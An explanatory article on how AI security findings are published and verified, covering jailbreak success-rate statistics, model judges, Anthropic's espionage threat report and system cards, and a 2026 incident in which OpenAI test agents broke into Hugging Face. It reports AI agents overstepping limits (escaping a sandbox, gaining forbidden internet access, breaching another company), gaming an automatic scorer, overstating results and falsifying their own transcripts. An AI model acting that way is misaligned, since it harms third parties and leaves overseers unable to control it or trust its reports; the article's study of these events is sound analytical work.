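# How AI security findings are published and checked: company reports, preprints, peer review and technical appendices

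## What it takes to check an AI security claim

AI security is the study of attacks on AI systems, defences against them, and the use of AI to attack other systems. One researcher might show that a chatbot gives out information its developer trained it to withhold. Another might build a filter to stop this, or measure how well a language model can break into a computer network. NIST, the US standards agency, makes similar distinctions in its draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025, which covers securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence and countering attacks that use AI. The agency also maintains a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on AI. The draft that NIST (2026) released for comment in November replaces the previous edition's "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence.

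AI security findings are published mainly as company reports, preprints and conference papers. Companies report on their own products and customers. Their threat reports describe real misuse or attacks they observed, and their system cards, published with a new model, report the developer's tests of the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Researchers post preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, usually on the open server arXiv, and publish conference papers, which other researchers have reviewed and accepted. The same work often appears first as a preprint and some months later as a conference paper.

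Outsiders who want to check a finding get different material depending on how it was published. A company may release only a summary, while a conference paper may come with working code. Whether that material is enough depends on the kind of claim. A single demonstration can show that an attack works, but a claim that a system resists attack may remain unsettled even after a million tests.

### Four kinds of claim

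The easiest claim to confirm is that an attack works, because one successful demonstration is enough, even if many other attempts fail. Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker against an AI system, often aims only to produce such a demonstration. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a type of "existence proof", which produces examples of bad behaviour without trying to estimate how common they are.

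Refuting the claim is harder. If a checker tries the same attack and fails, the developer may have fixed the model since the original test, or the checker may have been unlucky, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The checker can still examine whether the original attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Mei and colleagues on automatic graders that wrongly scored chatbots' made-up answers as successful attacks.

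To claim that a defence holds is to claim that no attack works, so one successful attack refutes the claim, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, gives an example from his own life: he had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years do not show that the password is safe, because an attacker may still guess it tomorrow. For the same reason, they cannot refute an expert who insists that it is unsafe. Herley concludes that nobody can disprove a statement of the form "without this safeguard you are not secure", and that security advice therefore piles up without ever being discarded.

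An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls resistance to such inputs a "negative goal", because the defender has to show that no attack succeeds. The paper asks researchers who propose a defence to state a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For images, it might cap how far any one pixel may change. Without a threat model, critics can either never refute the claim that a defence works or refute it trivially, since an attacker without limits always succeeds. An attack that exceeds the stated cap may be well worth publishing, but it does not refute the claim, which covers only attacks within the cap.

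The usual measure of a defence against altered inputs is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still gets right while under attack. A tester can estimate ordinary accuracy, which is an average, from a few hundred or a few thousand random inputs. Robust accuracy is harder to measure because it concerns the worst case, so an input counts as correct only if no altered version within the permitted limit makes the model err. Testers can rarely search all the altered versions, so they run the best attacks they have. The result is an upper bound on the true figure, and an attack they did not think of may lower it.

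Random testing is a poor substitute for deliberately searching for failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a system that fails once in a billion tries has less than a 0.1% chance of showing a failure in a million random trials, though an attacker who searches for that failure may find it. They therefore put most weight on adaptive attacks, which a tester designs against the particular defence.

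A mathematical proof of security holds only under its assumptions. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (2024) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel. Murray and colleagues proved that information stored in the system flows only where its security policy permits. Five years later, Spectre, a flaw in processors, violated the proven property. The proof described the software, and the flaw was in the chip beneath it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) concludes more generally that security claims advance by counterexample, as Karl Popper argued for scientific theories and Imre Lakatos for mathematical theorems.

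A claim that a model succeeds at a certain rate, or that an attack does, needs repeated runs and a rule for scoring them. A basketball player who says that she makes 70% of her free throws has to take a good many shots, and everyone has to agree beforehand whether a second try counts. In AI security the common figure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal. Chouldechova and colleagues show how far this figure can move with the scoring rule. They re-examined a paper by Huang and colleagues on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a chatbot to comply with requests that it should refuse. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established rival. For the rival, they scored a single answer to each request. For their own method they generated 392 answers to each request, picked the most promising one and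 scored that. With so many tries, even a 1% chance of success per try becomes near certainty:

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The 89% and the 31% therefore measure different things, and they do not show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of a high score could come from repetition alone. They took the harmful requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues and put each one to one of the same models 50 times without a jailbreak, counting a request as successful if any attempt worked. The success rate was 83%, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak in the original comparison, which used a somewhat different grader.

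Someone also has to apply the scoring rule, and in this field the judge is often another language model. Its mistakes do not cancel out. Suppose that attacks truly succeed at rate *a*, that the judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes, and that it wrongly passes a share *f* of the failures. On average the measured rate is then

*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems on which attacks succeed exactly half the time, and a judge that classifies about 80% of the answers from each correctly. The measured success rates are nevertheless 60% for one system and 46% for the other. These rates would result if the judge recognised 90% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counted 30% of failed ones as successes, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. The second system would look safer to a reader only because the judge is less likely to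 count attacks on it as successes.

Claims that a defence works also often rely on attack success rates. If attacks succeeded 40% of the time before the defence and 2% after, for example, that drop is evidence about the attacks the researchers tried. It is evidence that the defence holds in general only to the extent that nobody can find a better attack. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers had quickly shown most proposed defences to be faulty.

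A claim that an attack happened has to be checked against records, because no experiment can rerun a past event. When the attacker used AI, the AI company can see what the user typed and how the model answered, but usually not what happened on the victim's machines. The victim can find the intrusion in its own logs, but may be unable to tell that a model wrote the commands. Either may be mistaken, or have reasons to exaggerate or downplay the event. An outsider can be much more confident in the claim when records from both sides agree.

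Organisations are still working out how to keep and share such traces. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to examine how organisations should log AI systems' activity, preserve forensic evidence and share technical evidence after an incident. The plans came from a workshop with more than 400 participants, who stressed that responders need access to useful evidence and a clear division of responsibilities among vendors.

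### What a checker needs

Testing a published claim requires the exact model version, the prompts and code, the data, the scoring rule and the raw logs.

The model version matters because companies sometimes change the model they sell under a given name. Each fixed, dated version is called a snapshot. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 attack attempts on each of two snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on one and 16.11% on the other, so a result reported only for "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could differ more than threefold depending on the snapshot. Downloadable models raise a similar problem because they circulate in copies compressed to different degrees. For one distribution of the model CodeLlama, the success rate was 18% without compression and 70% with the strongest compression. Evertz and colleagues also examined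 72 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024 that studied the security of language models or used them for security tasks. Of these, 53 (73.6%) gave too little detail to identify the model, and none of the 53 discussed the problem.

A checker needs the exact prompts, since small changes in phrasing can change a model's answers drastically. The code should show how the researchers ran the model and turned its answers into a score. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and that the accompanying code often leaves out the calculation.

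The data are the test cases and any material the researchers used to train a model. Reading them can overturn a result without new experiments. Chu and colleagues had reported attack success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for requests that broke the company's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, might do so in seven and would not in two. Elsewhere in the same set of "harmful" requests, they found one for tips on using adult dating apps. Access to the data also lets a checker look for leakage, where a model has seen the test cases in training. When Evertz and colleagues deliberately leaked 20% of the test cases to models that detect software flaws, the models' scores rose by about 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

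The published scoring rule has to specify what counts as success, how many tries each case gets, and who or what decides. If a model decides, the publication should include the model's error rates separately for each system it judged.

Raw logs record the answer and verdict for every run. A checker can use them to apply a different rule to the same answers, such as scoring only the first of 392. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the logged data were not enough for such a reanalysis. For a claim that an attack happened, the logs are nearly all the evidence, and the victim or the company making the claim usually holds them.

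### Reproduction, replication and generalisation

People use "reproduce" and "replicate" loosely, and the two words have at times swapped meanings between fields. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues tried to run the code behind a decade of security papers. Their paper, *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), uses the US National Academies' definitions.

Reproduction means getting consistent results from the original data and code in the same computing environment. In AI security, a checker would run the original attack code and prompts on the same model snapshot. Outsiders cannot do this once the developer has withdrawn that snapshot. A successful reproduction confirms that the reported result follows from the materials, but not that the materials are sound. Olszewski and colleagues warn that an error in the code will also affect the reproduced result. For example, a judge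 that scores invented answers as successful attacks will do so again when the checker runs it.

Replication means asking the same question again with new data or different methods. A checker might write a new set of harmful requests and have people grade the model's answers. Because chance affects the results, a single replication does not settle whether the original result was true, whether it succeeds or fails. Confidence comes from many attempts with consistent results.

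A result generalises if it carries over to other settings, such as a larger model or another company's model. Authors often assume that it does. Evertz and colleagues found that 34 of the 72 papers they examined extended their conclusions, at least in part, to models that had not been tested.

### Two research communities

Both computer security researchers and machine-learning researchers publish this work, partly because they want different things from it. Carlini and colleagues list several motives for studying adversarial examples. One is to protect a system from real attackers, the traditional concern of computer security. Others are to learn how a model behaves in the worst case and to measure how far machines still fall short of human perception. These are questions about machine learning itself, whether or not an attacker exists.

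Security and machine learning researchers both publish mainly at conferences. The four leading security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the USENIX Security Symposium, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). The leading machine learning conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Olszewski and colleagues surveyed papers only from the four security conferences. Evertz and colleagues also included four software engineering conferences. Neither survey therefore measures the reliability of papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

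## Company reports of real attacks and incidents

Usually only the AI company can see an attacker's exchanges with its model, so its threat report is often the only public account of what the model did. The company's monitoring software flags unusual activity on an account, and investigators look for related accounts and try to work out what the users were doing. They may ban the accounts and warn the victims and the authorities. The company decides whether and when to publish a report and how much detail to include. Unlike a conference paper, the report does not need approval from outside reviewers.

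Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the much-discussed report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* on 13 November 2025. It describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September. Over the next ten days, Anthropic's threat intelligence team traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims and authorities. The team used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

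A company's report of an attack can cover only what is in the company's records. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only how people use Claude, but adds that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". It gives no data on other companies' models to support this.

### Indicators of compromise

Outsiders can check a threat report more easily if it includes indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack that others can search for in their own records. Examples include an IP address the attacker connected from, a web domain the attacker controlled, the sender's address on a fraudulent email and the hash of a malicious file. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and almost any change to a file produces a different one.

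Suppose a threat report lists an IP address and states that attackers used it between 3 and 20 September. Security staff at a bank can search their connection logs for that address. A login from it to an internal server on 9 September would give them reason to suspect a break-in, and would also be independent evidence for the report. Matches at several unconnected organisations would make it hard to argue that the publisher had invented or misread the attack.

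A single match with a published indicator is only a lead, because unrelated customers of a hosting company can share an IP address. Attackers also read threat reports and can switch to new addresses and files, so the indicator may not match their next attack. It remains useful for searching old logs.

Indicators rarely show whether the attacker used AI. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity published a report, with indicators, on a group it calls UTA0388, which it believes is linked to China. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Volexity had high confidence that the group used language models, but conceded that no single piece of evidence could prove it. The firm based its judgement on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on some nonsensical decisions in them. Defenders could use the indicators to search their own systems for traces of the group, but had to trust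 Volexity's judgement that it used AI.

### Anthropic's espionage report

Anthropic, by contrast, could see the AI's part in the operation directly, but it published nothing an outsider could use to find the intrusions. Its 13-page report attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Some readers confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens with the claim that the group had breached at least 30 organisations.

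The report divides the operation into six phases and explains what Claude did in each and where a person stepped in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. According to the report, Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

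The most quoted figure is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic says it derived this from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but does not give the calculation or the unit, which could be hours, requests or completed tasks. If the unit were working time, the two examples would put the AI's share between about 86% and 99%.

The share also depends on which work counts. The report refers to "tactical" work, while the summary on Anthropic's website refers to 80 to 90% of "the campaign". Before the campaign began, the attackers had to build the software that gave Claude its tasks and connected it to hacking tools. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people did this work and that it was the hardest part of the system. He estimated that the operation would have needed a team of about ten without Claude,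 and said that the company did not consider the operation fully automatic.

The report names no victims and includes no indicators of compromise, prompts or logs. It describes the attackers' software as mostly standard open-source tools but, as The Stack pointed out, does not name any of them. It presents the link to the Chinese state as fact without giving the evidence, whereas the summary describes the link as a high-confidence assessment.

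Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons for that assessment but said he could not disclose everything. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. Its members mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence, since many employers in several countries keep the same hours and a careful group could fake them. The overlap in infrastructure may be much stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot examine it.

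The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had claimed that the AI made thousands of requests per second at its peak. The corrected version reads "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate perhaps a hundred or more times lower. As of August 2026, the page listed no other factual correction. The error had already spread before the correction. In SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, Mike Bell, the founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, repeated the original rate and asked how the group had paid for so many requests. Readers without the logs could not have worked out the true rate.

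### How security experts received it

Much of the criticism concerned the missing evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, objected that the report had no indicators, that defenders could already detect the techniques it described, and that it gave them nothing to act on. The Stack quotes a security specialist who writes as djnn as saying that the report "smells like bullshit". Djnn wrote that such a report would normally include domain names, file hashes, the addresses and dates of fraudulent emails, and the names of the attackers' tools.

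Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. He also doubted that the attackers could get better results from the models than everyone else.

With Beaumont's indicators, an organisation could find out whether GTG-1002 had broken into its network. Even a long list of them would not show whether a person or Claude had started a suspicious connection, because it would look much the same in the organisation's records either way. To check Anthropic's main claim, the 80 to 90% figure, an outsider would need the logs Tentler mentioned, Anthropic's timestamped records of prompts and answers.

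Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic benefits from appearing both powerful and responsible, which is a good reason to ask for evidence. But the report also contains admissions that make poor advertising, such as that the model invented credentials and that the attackers used prompts to get past its safeguards.

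Two commentators found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model, but they took the point in opposite directions. The hacker and writer known as The Grugq asked why they would need one if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice strange because Anthropic was likely to notice. She told CyberScoop that the hackers wanted people to see them, perhaps as a message to Washington. Both are guesses about what a spy agency would do, and neither helps much in judging the report.

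More sympathetic readers took the report as probably true but incomplete. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which the attackers could have done with ordinary tools. Bell found the account technically plausible. He looked for confirmation from victims, governments and independent researchers, but cautioned that this often takes time because victims must finish their own investigations and governments are careful about naming another state.

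Anthropic had in fact shared indicators, though not with the public. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had passed them to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. It did not want to give them to the general public, he explained, without going into why. Some organisations could therefore check part of the report. Their checks would help other readers only if they published what they found, and the report cites no such confirmation. (The general reasons for holding details back come up again in "Withholding dangerous details while supporting the claim".)

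### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. An agent is a model that can take a long series of actions, such as running commands, with little human direction. These agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests how well models can exploit software flaws. In this case, both Hugging Face and OpenAI kept records and published accounts of the break-in.

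Hugging Face was the first to report the attack on its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had entered part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, hired outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. It did not know whose model had been used, and suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an open one without restrictions. The main model involved was in fact an unreleased research model inside OpenAI.

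OpenAI did not know this either. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, though it had not yet seen any sign of a connection to the intrusion. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and alerted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion, and its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail, because it was how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

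The credentials, account and server name served as indicators of compromise. Each company had found them separately, and the match was how they learned that they were investigating the same event.

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, which Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls "extremely detailed". Elastic, which sells security software, used the timeline to match each stage of the intrusion to detection rules that its customers can switch on. Elastic did this partly to advertise its product, but the matching required the kind of detail that Beaumont had found lacking in Anthropic's report.

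*Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by another security firm, HiddenLayer, describes two public repositories where the company's monitoring found files left by the agents. HiddenLayer catalogued 547 items and downloaded 510 of them, including the agents' tools and some stolen files. The company sells security services, so it gains from interest in the incident, but its copies offer a check on OpenAI and Hugging Face because it collected them from public pages without relying on either company for access.

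OpenAI described the incident at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published its technical report on 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found the 37-page document notably less technical than Hugging Face's. Hugging Face included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report was almost entirely text, with a table of events at the end. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security firm it had retained to assist its lawyers, helped validate key findings.

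### What METR and Redwood saw

On the same day, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a joint 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It describes what the three researchers found and the terms on which they worked. OpenAI had first planned a single two-day visit, but the researchers spent six days at its offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

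The later visits mattered because the first set of records was too narrow. During the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to miss agents that had taken no part. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them repeats, from agents that had used an improvised message board. The researchers also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

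Wijk and colleagues then tested how complete the collection was by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had gaps, however, so they recorded only a little over 90% of the activity itself.

The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could request more records, but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. In late July, METR had set out what a thorough investigation would require. According to the news site The Decoder, METR's requirements included running every model involved to see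 whether the behaviour recurred, and searching the training data for similar incidents.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the researchers. The questions covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but not OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The researchers could describe the terms they worked under, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. Their private report contained more than a hundred excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty word for word. They paraphrased others, and stated on the cover that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

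Wijk and colleagues also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They admit that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating the text, but they stand by their conclusions.

The researchers also had far too much material to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They took some time to notice its mistakes, which included leaving out a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. Hugging Face had also used a language model, GLM-5.2, to reconstruct events from its log. Both accounts could therefore contain the kind of error that model judges make when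 scoring attacks.

The records were not entirely reliable, because some agents had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts. The researchers found such changes in about 7% of the transcripts, all small and easy to spot. They looked for larger changes and found none, but could not rule them out.

### Where the accounts agree and differ

The accounts agree on when the main attack took place and which models were responsible. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruder on 13 July, and the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read show the agents losing access that day. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to its internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents involved were the internal model and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

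Both also cite unsolvable tasks as a cause. In an ExploitGym task, the agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of secret text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate from the test's developers, that about 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. The two figures may be compatible because OpenAI's scoring checked only the flag, so a model that obtained it another way could get credit for a task that was impossible to solve as intended.

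The accounts differ most on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Early reports assumed that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they were looking for these in Hugging Face's datasets, and HiddenLayer gave a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the flags. In their written reasoning, the agents mostly treated Hugging Face as a place to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get past a check that they expected but that OpenAI had not included. OpenAI's summary contains both explanations. It lists the search for solutions online as a main reason, and later describes agents that had already held the flag for days but continued the attack because of the scorer.

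Hugging Face's records could hardly have shown whether the agents were looking for answers or trying to understand the scorer. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a statement that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. An agent with either motive might have taken these datasets. The best evidence about motive is the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI had.

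OpenAI's report describes the damage more specifically than Hugging Face's first announcement did. OpenAI states that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle its datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. METR and Redwood did not check these figures because the extent of the breach was outside their seven questions.

OpenAI's failure to act sooner also lay outside those questions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that the evidence for this failure comes from OpenAI itself. A team at the company had noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop it. A company has little reason to invent such admissions, but readers cannot tell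 whether OpenAI left any out.

Forlini also noted that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt given to the agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI instructed each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. This makes it harder to explain the attack as a misunderstanding of the task, though outsiders would still need the full wording to repeat the test. The three researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and they were not assigned to confirm its claims.

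## System cards and the reports of outside testers

A system card describes what the developer found when it tested a new model before release, whereas a threat report describes what people did with a model already on sale. The tests in a system card include how well the model can hack and how reliably its safeguards prevent misuse. Other people can in principle repeat these tests, and developers let a few organisations do so before the release.

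### What a system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted. The card covers the risk of catastrophic misuse, cybersecurity, safeguards, the model's behaviour as an agent, its alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intended), its welfare and its general abilities.

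The cybersecurity chapter takes up 14 of those pages. It begins with the model's success rates on four tests of its ability to find or exploit software flaws. It then describes which requests the safeguards cover and how they held up when Anthropic's staff and outsiders tried to get past them. OpenAI arranged its card for GPT-5.5 similarly, with its own hacking tests followed by results from the security firm Irregular and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

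Anthropic writes its own system cards, and it ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. It also had outside evaluators test versions of the model with and without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and it considered their findings when deciding on the launch. The evaluators are responsible for their own tests, and no outsider has to approve the card as a whole. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, objected to this arrangement in a talk described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, saying that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

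Developers publish some findings that embarrass them. Anthropic disclosed in the Mythos 5.1 card that the model had exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software, and read files it was not supposed to reach. The tester noticed this, but Anthropic itself rated the incident as low severity.

### The cybersecurity findings for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. In the executive summary, Anthropic claims that the model did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 and the older Claude Opus 5 on every cybersecurity test reported in the card. Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop new offensive capabilities. It considers the model's safeguards about as robust as Fable 5.1's, and it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

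The summary names the models and describes the results, but gives no figures for cybersecurity. It omits the names of the tests, the prompts and code, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the logs, all of which a checker needs. The comparison covers only the tests "we report in this system card", which leaves open whether Anthropic ran others.

A card's later chapters can fill some of these gaps. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic names the four hacking tests, gives each its own section, and notes throughout whether a result belongs to Fable or to Mythos. It says it tested the final snapshot unless otherwise stated. For other companies' models, however, it mostly copied scores from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards. A comparison between Claude and a rival may therefore use a different number of tries or different scoring rules for each model, as in the jailbreak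 comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized.

One of the four tests is ExploitGym, which was behind the Hugging Face break-in. Some of its tasks cannot be solved as intended, so readers need to know whether the developer gave credit for answers the model obtained another way in order to interpret a score.

Rerunning the tests would be difficult even with every prompt and script. Few people have access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's safeguards block some harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. If Fable failed an outsider's hacking test, the model might have lacked the ability, or the safeguards might have blocked it.

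The strength of the claim about jailbreaks depends on how thoroughly the testers searched for them, but the summary describes neither the testers nor their effort. Anthropic did not rely entirely on the result, since it temporarily set the safeguards to block more than they need to.

Elsewhere in the summary, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of tests, which covered its use as a programming and computer-operating agent. It also helped most often with legitimate security work. Anthropic ran these tests without the product's extra safeguards, so the low refusal rate may overstate what a customer could get the model to do.

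### On what terms outsiders test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by AI developers, lists three uses for outside assessments: to confirm a developer's result, to test the same claim by independent methods, and to bring in expertise the developer lacks. A mention of "external testers" in a system card could refer to testing for any of these purposes.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators that tested the model before release, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026) studied whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, so its testing doesn't support the company's cybersecurity claims. METR had ten business days of access through an API, which let it send requests to the model on Anthropic's servers, and it gave the model five tasks.

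Anthropic writes in the card's summary that external testing "produced findings consistent with" its conclusion that the model's research abilities remain below a certain level of concern. METR says it gathered evidence about research ability, but did not set out to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies and did not assess the model's alignment. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only Anthropic's would probably think METR had checked more than it did.

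METR received no payment for this work. It drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version for the card.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, and could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Testers want a version without safeguards because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. They also need the ordinary version to learn what the public could do with it. A report that omits which version the testers used is therefore hard to interpret, particularly if the model scored badly.

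METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. According to METR, both sides understood that OpenAI would look only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But METR points out that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

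### Three in ten and six in ten

AISI tests hacking ability on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The simulation divides an attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the model, which starts without any passwords, has to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

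In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that preceded Mythos 5 and 5.1, became the first model to complete all 32 steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

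The success rate seems to have doubled, but ten attempts are few. A model that truly succeeds 45% of the time could easily finish three times in one set of ten and six times in the next. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this problem, gives the range of true rates that fit an observed result reasonably well. If a share *p* of *n* attempts succeeded, the 95% interval is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

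with *z* = 1.96. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, *p* is 0.3 and *z*²/*n* is about 0.384. The middle of the range is then (0.3 + 0.192)/1.384, or about 0.36, and the formula adds and subtracts about 0.25. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 60%. For 6 in 10, the range is 31 to 83%.

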